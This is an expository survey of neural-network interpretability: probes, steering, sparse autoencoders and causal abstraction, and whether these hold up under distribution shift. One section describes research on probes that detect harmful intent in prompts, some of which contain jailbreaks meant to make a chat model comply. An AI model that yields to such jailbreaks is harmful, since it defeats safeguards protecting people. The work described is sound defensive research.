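# Understanding a neural network's internal variables and controlling its behaviour under distribution shift

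## What do understanding, control and robustness mean for a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each part of one layer acts on the next. Instead of writing rules by hand, people use a training procedure that feeds the network many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network can work very well even when its makers have little idea how. Interpretability is the field of research that looks inside trained networks to find out how they work. Much of its appeal rests on the hope that people who understand a network should be able to correct it, and that the corrected network should keep working when conditions change. Whether understanding does lead to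 control and robustness in this way is an open question.

### Activations and internal variables

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which become the next layer's input. A researcher can record every activation and overwrite any of them while the network runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and change every small part exactly. They also observe that the weights and the arithmetic already account for everything the network does, so in one sense there is nothing left to discover. But an account made of raw numbers doesn't help a human reader understand the principles at work.

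Researchers therefore look for a smaller set of internal variables. An internal variable is a quantity that the activations encode, such as the position of a name in a sentence, whether or not the network uses it. These variables rarely correspond to single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more variables than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each variable is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations, and the network can represent them all this way as long as only a few are active at once.

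### Distribution shift and shortcuts

Training examples come from particular sources and times, such as certain hospitals, cameras or years. The training distribution is the pattern they follow, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct answers. A distribution shift is a change between the inputs on which people trained or studied a network and the inputs it later receives. Those later inputs are called out-of-distribution.

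Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well in training by recognising the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention a real case, in which networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

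The pasture and the metal token are shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not after a shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this definition exact by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part gives. In deployment, the spurious part adds nothing once the core part is known. Under this definition, using a shortcut is not an error on the training data, because it improves predictions there.

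Ordinary training also tends to entrench shortcuts, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. Once the network fits most examples with the shortcut, those examples have little further effect on the weights, and the network overfits the few exceptions instead of learning the core feature.

Not every shift breaks a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" to mean a change in the mix of right answers, as when a clinic starts to see more sick patients. In a mechanism shift, the inputs that go with a given answer change, as when photos start to show cows on beaches.

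### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations. To look for sentiment, for instance, a researcher records a layer's activations on many reviews, labels each review positive or negative, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer contains information about sentiment, but the network may not use it.

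In ablation, a researcher sets an activation, or a direction in the activations, to zero and checks whether a behaviour disappears. If it does, this suggests that the ablated part is necessary "on a distribution", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so the part may matter less on other inputs.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. Copying from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" may change the answer from Paris to Rome, which indicates where in the network the country affects the answer. The researcher can also use these swaps to test a simpler causal model that predicts the result of each one. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and a model that predicts every result correctly is a causal abstraction of the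 network. However, a high score has known weaknesses as evidence and may not carry over to new inputs.

Steering changes a network's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might add a direction associated with politeness, scaled up or down, and read the replies. If the replies become more polite, this shows that the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour in that context. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the added vector may bypass the computation that normally produces the behaviour.

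A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features. Its main advantage over a probe is that it doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. However, the reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's language model GPT-4, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

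### The causal ladder

These tools support claims of different strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, and its running example is a language model refusing a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | Tools that reach it |
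|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, interchange interventions, steering |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | None of the five alone |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not settle a question on the rung above. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer may cause refusal, but the result is equally compatible with an earlier variable causing both the activations and the refusal. Sparse autoencoder features, however sensible they look, show only association until someone ablates them or steers with them.

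Counterfactual questions are harder because they concern a single case that has already happened. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A counterfactual question is what it would have written if one layer had held the activations it has for the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the hidden circumstances of the original run, make the change, then compute the outcome with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching includes only the second step.

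In a language model, the circumstances to hold fixed include the randomness in word choice. The model picks each word partly at random, so a new run after an intervention can differ because of the intervention or because of chance. To separate these effects, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat each word choice as a fixed rule applied to the model's scores plus random noise in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They infer noise that fits the original text and reuse it after the intervention. The rule is an assumption, since two models can agree on the result of every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. With the noise held fixed, they found that common interventions had side effects, with changes aimed at gender also altering unrelated completions.

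If a classifier has no randomness, researchers can observe the effect of changing one activation instead of inferring it. They run the same input again with that activation overwritten, and the output is what the network would have produced with the new value. A single run cannot show whether the activation corresponds to the concept they have in mind.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to bad experiments, which seems fair, since a verb like "encodes" can mean several things.

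The ladder also leaves out whether a result holds for other kinds of prompts, which matters a great deal under distribution shift. An intervention's success on a thousand prompts is good evidence about prompts of that kind, but reaching a higher rung does not by itself extend the result to other kinds.

### Forecasts, control and robustness

Three quantities are easy to run together, and all of them can be measured.

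Understanding a neural network means having a true account of its internals. The main test of understanding is whether a person can forecast the network's output on a new input. A forecast is correct if it matches that output, even when the output itself is wrong. The test is imperfect because people can forecast well from past behaviour alone, and anyone with a copy of the network can forecast perfectly by running it. Good forecasts are therefore the strongest evidence of understanding when they come from an account much shorter than the network itself.

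A person's control over a neural network is their ability to change its behaviour in a way they choose. A fair measure of control includes both how often the chosen change occurs and how much else changes with it.

Robustness is how well the network performs after a distribution shift, and it doesn't depend on an observer. Researchers often measure it as worst-group accuracy. They divide the test inputs into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

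Some definitions of understanding combine prediction and control. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Under this definition, a researcher who can use that knowledge either to predict the network's behaviour or to edit the network has understood it, even if they cannot do both. Others hold different views of what understanding is, but researchers can measure prediction and control separately without choosing between these views.

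### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier must answer yes or no, and each answer is correct for half the inputs. It receives two yes-or-no features. The stable feature matches the correct answer 80% of the time in all conditions, while the shortcut matches it 95% of the time in training. Given the correct answer, the features are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

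For independent evidence of this kind, the best classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

- stable feature: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39
- shortcut: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The classifier counts yes as +1 and no as −1, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive. When the features agree, the sum is far from zero and the classifier is about 99% confident. When they disagree, the shortcut determines the answer because its weight is larger, and the confidence is about 83%. The stable feature therefore affects only the confidence. The classifier's answer always matches the shortcut, and it scores 95% in training.

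Now suppose conditions change so that the shortcut agrees with the right answer only 10% of the time. The definition of a shortcut requires only that the feature become uninformative, but here it usually points to the wrong answer.

| Stable feature | Shortcut | Share of inputs in training | Share after the shift | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 8% | right |
| right | wrong | 4% | 72% | wrong |
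| wrong | right | 19% | 2% | right |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 18% | wrong |

The score falls from 95% to 10%, though the classifier has not changed. When the features disagree, the classifier is still 83% confident in its answer. That confidence was accurate in training, where the classifier got 19 of every 23 such inputs right, but after the shift it gets about 3% of them right.

Someone who has read the two weights knows that the output always equals the shortcut, so they can forecast every output correctly before and after the shift. Without reading the weights, a person who expects the classifier to be right forecasts 95% of outputs correctly before the shift and 10% after it. Reading the weights therefore improves forecasting accuracy by 90 percentage points after the shift, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust, because the classifier's own accuracy is still 10%.

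The forecaster knows the output for each input, but that isn't enough to predict the score, which also depends on how often the shortcut will agree. The weights don't contain that information. Looking inside is also only a convenience in a system this small, because two binary features allow only four inputs, and anyone who tries all four learns the same rule. Internal knowledge can only add something when there are too many possible inputs to try.

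Editing the classifier's weights is a form of control. Setting the shortcut's weight to zero makes the classifier rely on the stable feature, so it scores 80% in both settings, which is 15 points lower in training and 70 points higher after the shift. Reading the weights made this edit possible, but the shortcut's weight of 2.94 does not show that the shortcut will fail. If the shortcut had stayed reliable and the other feature had failed, the same edit would have removed the more useful feature. Someone who knew the coming shift exactly would give the shortcut a negative weight instead of zero. When a feature is right only 10% of the time, the opposite of what it indicates is right 90% of the time. Its weight would then be ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −2.20, and a classifier with that weight would score 90% after the shift and 5% under the old conditions.

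Retraining the classifier on data in which the shortcut agrees with the right answer half the time also reaches 80%. The shortcut's log-odds are then ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, so training arrives at weights of 1.39 and 0. This is the same classifier that the edit produced, but nobody had to look inside the network to get it. Rebalancing the data in this way is the usual remedy for shortcuts. However, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* notes that such methods often require knowing the exact shift to guard against, and that realistic data may hold many shortcuts at once. Both the edit and the retraining depend on knowing which feature will stop being reliable.

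### From the example to real networks

The example is a simplified version of published ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a stable feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time and an unstable one that agrees 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other. The best classifier for the training data follows the unstable feature, so it is wrong 90% of the time when that feature's agreement drops to 10%.

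Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier created the same situation for a trained network, using images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. The researchers tinted each image red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but usually predicted the wrong label after the shift. The network scored 87.4% in the training settings and 17.1% after the shift. A rule that only copied the colour would have scored 10% after the shift, so the network made some use of shape. A network of the same kind, trained and tested on images without the colour, scored 73.0% after the shift.

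Networks trained on photographs also seem to contain something like the two weighted features. Kirichenko and colleagues used the Waterbirds dataset, whose images show land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The task is to name the type of bird, and the background is the shortcut. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then measured worst-group accuracy with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

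| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, backgrounds present | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The values in the column for grey backgrounds barely change. Even the network trained without any mismatched birds had learned to tell the birds apart, and it failed because the background outweighed the bird in its final layer. The networks' scores for each answer were close to the sum of a background part and a bird part, as in the two-feature classifier. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images with balanced backgrounds, greatly raised worst-group accuracy. These networks had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have helped them learn about birds. The core feature was much harder to recover in a test without this earlier training, where a simple digit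 predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was a small picture of a car or a truck.

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the relative weight of bird and background features without having to identify which activations represented them. The same correction can be made by hand in the two-feature classifier, where each variable is a separate input with its own weight. In a real network, someone must first find the variables, and they may be entangled, so that changing one also changes others.

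Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using two language models and sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse autoencoder features tracked only one of the four concepts, but each concept was typically spread across about ten features. Steering with the single best feature for a concept often shifted other concepts too. A network like that may have no single weight that is used only for the shortcut.

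## When does an account of a network's internal variables hold on new inputs?

Editing a network through its internal variables requires first finding the right ones. Researchers usually judge an account of a network's internals by whether the proposed variables reproduce the activations, or whether interventions on them have the predicted effects. But several accounts can fit the tested inputs equally well and still give different predictions for new ones.

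### Why a good fit does not fix the variables

A variable is identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as renaming it or measuring it in other units. These changes are harmless because every statement about the variable translates directly, but mixing it with another variable is not.

Suppose a layer has two activations. One carries a text's formality, *a*, and the other its sentiment, *b*. A researcher who doesn't know this describes the layer with two different variables:

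- u = (a + b) / √2
- v = (b − a) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A text with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 has *u* ≈ 2.83 and *v* ≈ −1.41. The researcher can recover both activations exactly, since *a* = (*u* − *v*) / √2 and *b* = (*u* + *v*) / √2, so the two descriptions fit equally well on every input. If *a* and *b* vary independently along bell curves of equal width, then so do *u* and *v*, and the researcher can't use the statistics of the activations to choose between the pairs either. But the two descriptions lead to different interventions. Setting *v* to zero changes this text's activations to *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, which alters both formality and sentiment.

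*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the problem for latent variables, which are variables that nobody observes directly. If the activations are y = Az, where z lists the latent variables and A is a matrix of directions, then y = (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M. The directions AM and the variables M⁻¹z therefore produce exactly the same activations as A and z.

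An extra assumption can decide between the two pairs. If every text in the data has either its formality or its sentiment at zero, (a, b) needs only one active variable per text, while (u, v) needs two. Assuming that few variables are active at once then selects (a, b). Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption, and it leads to the right variables only if the network's own variables are sparse.

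### Any network can match any algorithm

The two descriptions above differ on what happens when someone changes a variable. An interchange intervention can test this difference, but the researcher must first decide which part of the activations counts as the variable, and that choice matters a great deal.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies the function that makes this choice, called an alignment map. It reversibly converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, so no information is lost. The researcher assigns some coordinates to a variable of the simpler algorithm, performs the interchange intervention on them, and converts the result back into activations. In practice, researchers train the map until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions.

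Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
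- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share activations, so the activations at any layer identify the whole input. After a swap, the coordinates therefore identify the inputs they came from. The map can send each such combination to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

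An existence theorem may not matter in practice, so they also trained alignment maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The networks for this task were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The second task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It used a small three-layer network.

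| Network | Solves the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes, random weights | No | 100% |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Near 100% |
| Three-layer network, random weights | No | Over 80% |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the results for random weights. A network with random weights has no method for finding the recipient of the keys, so its perfect score must come from the map. Each map for the language models was trained on a million interventions and could change half of a layer's coordinates.

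Training does not always find the map that the theorem proves exists. On the equality task, one algorithm just copied the first item into its internal variable, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but could not get above 55% on 1.28 million. An analyst is therefore less easily fooled than the theorem suggests, though the results on random networks show that an analyst can be fooled on an ordinary interpretability task.

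### What linear maps restore, and what they assume

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but cannot bend them. The score then depends on the network again. In the 410-million-weight model, which began to solve the names task around training step 3,000, the linear score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The most flexible maps scored near 100% before and throughout training.

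In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to carry that algorithm's intermediate results. The two candidate algorithms computed "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", which always have the same value but require different intermediate results. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored perfectly from the second layer on, and the wrong one scored around 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm the network used. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly.

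This shows that linear maps can be used to distinguish two algorithms when the activations encode the variables linearly. But training had placed the intermediate results in designated activations, so the encoding was linear by construction. In an ordinary network the encoding may not be linear, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption but say they can't justify it formally.

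### How new inputs separate the accounts

In the paper's main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. Its appendix reports a test on names that had never appeared in the map's training. No map worked for the random network, while for the trained network the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. Testing on new names is therefore another way to expose the false account, and it doesn't require assuming that the network's variables are linear. The result covers one model and one kind of shift, but it suggests that high interchange intervention accuracy means much more when the test inputs differ from those used to fit the map.

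An account that is true of a network on familiar inputs can also fail on others because it leaves out something that didn't matter on the familiar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested for this by building simplified versions of small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer's attention heads control which earlier positions in a text affect the current one. The researchers simplified the numbers a head uses for this, ran the simplified network, and measured how well it forecast the original by checking whether the two gave the same predictions.

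The networks' first task was to close brackets in the right order. They trained on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Their accuracy was perfect on patterns seen in training, near-perfect on new patterns of the same depth, and about 75% on deeper nesting. The second layer found the most recent unclosed bracket, much as a human-written algorithm would.

One simplification kept only the four directions along which the head's numbers varied most. The simplified network agreed with the original on nearly every prediction for familiar patterns, but it often failed on new patterns that the original handled. Anyone relying on it would therefore have underestimated the original network's robustness. Friedman and colleagues traced these failures to fine distinctions between depths that the simplified network missed. The strongest directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether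 a depth was odd or even, which were usually enough for familiar patterns.

Another simplification made the head attend only to its top choice instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so overestimated the original's performance. This simplification used no training data, so such errors don't come only from fitting an account to a narrow sample.

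The pattern also appeared in larger networks that were trained to predict the next character of Java code and then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was lower in the new languages, and the gap was widest for closing brackets and for repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copied earlier names cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Whether a simplified account holds therefore depends on the type of shift and on how precisely the network must use the variable.

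### Sparse autoencoders and probes under shift

Sparse autoencoders seemed a promising way to reduce this fragility. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation in a layer, including any that happen to correlate with the label in its training data. A probe restricted to a few interpretable features should be less likely to rely on such accidental correlations. Three tests in 2025 compared the two kinds of probe on shifted inputs. They scored the probes' labels, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and not the network's own robustness.

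*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoder probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on activations from Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. The measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even without a distribution shift, adding sparse autoencoder probes to the baseline methods slightly lowered the average AUC of the method chosen on validation data.

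Shifted versions of eight of the datasets, either created or found for the study, supplied 300 examples each. Three changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, usually generalised better to the shifted data than the sparse autoencoder probe.

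One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", had been accurate only for English text. The researchers could not have told from the English data whether the feature responded to the idea of a living room or only to the English words.

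To test whether unrelated features were worsening the probes' performance, the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the more relevant features themselves were failing to carry over.

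In a post from the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of the same Gemma model. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text added to get a model to comply. Some prompts with harmful wording had harmless instructions around them, such as a request to count the words. The 3,850 shifted prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

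A linear probe generalised almost perfectly to the shifted prompts. Probes on the single best sparse autoencoder feature did much worse, even on the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test prompts, but did clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations showed how much relevant information the reconstruction had dropped.

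| Measure | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations, AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Performance lost by using the reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, after extra training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss from the original sparse autoencoder was about 27 times larger on shifted prompts than on new prompts of the familiar kind. Its reconstruction had left out information that mattered on the shifted prompts, though it seemed almost complete for this task on the familiar ones.

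The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. The team had used one to discover that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes. Without those corrections, the linear probe might have learned to use the presence of questions as a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to find similar flaws in their own datasets, but then showed that a linear probe could reveal them too.

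Linear probes did less well in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which examined answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available to the model. The researchers selected features and trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. The shifted tests used another set of passage questions called IDK, yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, equations that might contain an unknown variable, and questions about the ages of celebrities and of people with invented names.

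The features and the linear probe both gave erratic results across subjects. The probe and several features did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. The features did badly on BoolQ. On celebrities, the probe did badly, while a few features did fairly well. Rewording the SQuAD prompt hardly affected either method, so robustness to small changes in phrasing did not predict robustness across subjects.

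For each of these datasets, some feature detected answerability with over 80% accuracy, but the search on SQuAD had often not ranked that feature highly. Linear probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied a great deal. Data from a single source was apparently not enough to choose between these directions.

This may also explain the contrast with harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained on several jailbreaks after removing the shortcuts they could find, whereas the answerability probes were trained on one style of question. The tasks also differ in other ways, and Smith and colleagues decline to generalise their result to all shifts.

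### Do these tests judge interpretability?

In a discussion of the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that experiments of this kind do not measure how well a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations. He argued that even with a perfect decomposition into understandable features, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which he thought could have been true but saw no strong reason to expect. He added that using a linear probe purely as a classifier is hardly interpretability either, since nobody learns anything from the direction it finds.

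The objection is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues had raised a version of it. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. If so, a probe limited to a few features would perform poorly even if the features were good. Features that track shortcuts may also be just as easy to find as those that track the real concept. One of the post's authors replied to Marks that a tool justified by its usefulness should still help with a task this important, and that such a large gap suggested the right concepts had not been found.

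This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. The probe that did worse on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions could use everything the autoencoder kept, so that result doesn't depend on whether sparse classifiers generalise well. The living-room feature doesn't depend on it either, because the feature's description was wrong about how it behaved in French.

Marks thought a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to this, but a language model chose the features, and the gains were small. Another reader in the discussion with Marks pointed out that the network might represent a slightly different concept of harm from the one used by the people who labelled the data. A feature could capture the network's concept exactly and still score badly against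 the labels. The reader suggested using features to predict whether the network would refuse, which would test how well they forecast the network's own behaviour.

### New combinations of familiar variables

Superposition may explain some of these failures. If a layer holds more variables than it has activations, a linear probe may fail to recover a variable even though the variable has its own direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at once. In theory, a suitable non-linear method can recover them from about 920 activations, whereas a linear method needs about 20,000, more than the roughly 4,000 in a typical language model layer.

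A small example shows how the problem can stay hidden until the inputs change. Suppose two activations, y₁ and y₂, carry three concepts, and each active concept adds its own direction to the total: (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (−1, −1) for the third. The training inputs contain only two of the three possible pairs, the first concept with the second and the second with the third. A linear probe for the first concept can use the difference between the two training points as its direction, which gives the score 2y₁ + y₂, with a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two points' scores.

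| Active concepts | Activations | First concept active? | Probe's score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | (1, 1) | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Second and third | (−1, 0) | No | −2 | No |
| First and third (new) | (0, −1) | Yes | −1 | No |

The probe classifies every training example correctly but gets the new pair wrong. In training, the first concept was present exactly when the third was absent, so the probe could succeed by partly tracking the third. Another linear rule, "yes if y₁ is above −0.5", gets all three cases right, but we cannot tell from the training data that it is better. When concepts can be active to different degrees, there may be no linear rule that works for every combination.

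For each new input, sparse coding searches for a small set of concepts whose directions add up to the observed activations. If the activations are (0, −1), the three directions are known, and no concept can have a negative strength, then the only solution with at most two active concepts is the first and third together. Sparse coding can find this pair even if the two concepts never occurred together in earlier data. A sparse autoencoder is also trained to use few active features, but a fixed encoder computes them in one step, and that encoder can learn to depend on which concepts usually occur together.

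Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and linear probes on artificial data in which some combinations appeared only after training. Given the true directions, sparse coding predicted the label correctly about 97% of the time on new combinations, with anything from 50 to 10,000 latent variables. When it had to learn the directions, it was still more accurate than linear probes (92% against 83%), as long as there were no more than about 500 latent variables. With many more, it learned the directions poorly and did worse than the probes. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probing the activations at any size.

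The sparse autoencoders failed mainly because the directions in their learned dictionary were substantially wrong. When the researchers kept that dictionary but replaced the encoder with a fresh search for each input, recovery barely improved. More data helped sparse coding, which recovered 100 latent variables almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, but it did not fix the sparse autoencoders. Common methods can therefore fail to recover variables that are recoverable in principle, and the hard part is finding the right directions, as the rotation example shows.

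Results on real language models are more modest. On eight text-classification datasets with a Gemma 2 model of 2 billion weights, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These tests involved no distribution shift. No public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so the evidence for the large advantage on new combinations comes only from artificial data.

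### Adapting the dictionary after a shift

If the directions that matter change with the inputs, another option is to update the dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. A layer's activations tend to concentrate along a limited set of directions, which they call the active subspace. Changing the inputs, for instance to another language, can rotate this subspace away from the one the dictionary covers. In the simplest case, where each subspace is a single line and the two lines differ by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a fraction sin²θ of the activations' squared length, which is a quarter at 30 degrees.

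Lim and colleagues prove a similar relation for larger subspaces. The avoidable part of the loss grows with the square of the distance between the dictionary's subspace and the new active subspace. Their method first rotates the dictionary onto the new subspace, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least, and then adjusts the individual directions to fit the new activations. Both steps have exact formulas, so the method needs no further training. It also needs no labels.

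The adapted dictionaries were judged on causal faithfulness, measured by removing features and observing the effect on the model's output. They matched or beat every alternative that involved training, including full retraining on the shifted data. A rotated subspace is therefore a plausible cause of at least some failures under shift.

However, the method does not change the encoder, so each input activates the same features to the same degree as before. A feature that does not activate on the French for "living room" would still not activate. The method does change the features' directions, and Lim and colleagues caution that a feature may no longer have the same meaning or effect. The method also needs a sample of activations from the new inputs, so it can correct an account only after the shift has begun.

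## Does a network generalise once it represents the separate factors in its data?

Describing a network's variables correctly does not make the network perform well on new inputs, but researchers have long hoped that having the right kind of variables would. In a disentangled representation, separate parts carry separate factors of the data, such as shape and colour. Suppose a network has learned from red triangles and blue squares. If it represents shape and colour separately, it should handle a blue triangle, because it has already seen that shape and that colour and only the combination is new.

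Combinatorial or compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factor values. This form of robustness is valuable because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten possible values each have only 100 values in total but ten billion combinations, so no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Tests with withheld combinations

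Most early tests used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder redraws the image from that list. The list is disentangled if each number tracks one factor. Some autoencoders, such as the β-VAE, add a training penalty that pushes the numbers to vary independently. Early experiments with these models seemed to support the idea that a network generalises once it represents the factors separately, but the results did not extend to harder tests, as *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) recounts.

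Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made the difficulty of the test explicit. One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of black-and-white images of a single shape that varies in type, size, rotation and position. In separate experiments, they withheld different images from training:

- a small block of combinations, namely small ellipses at certain rotations in one corner
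- all squares in the right half of the image, though the networks saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right
- everything in the right half

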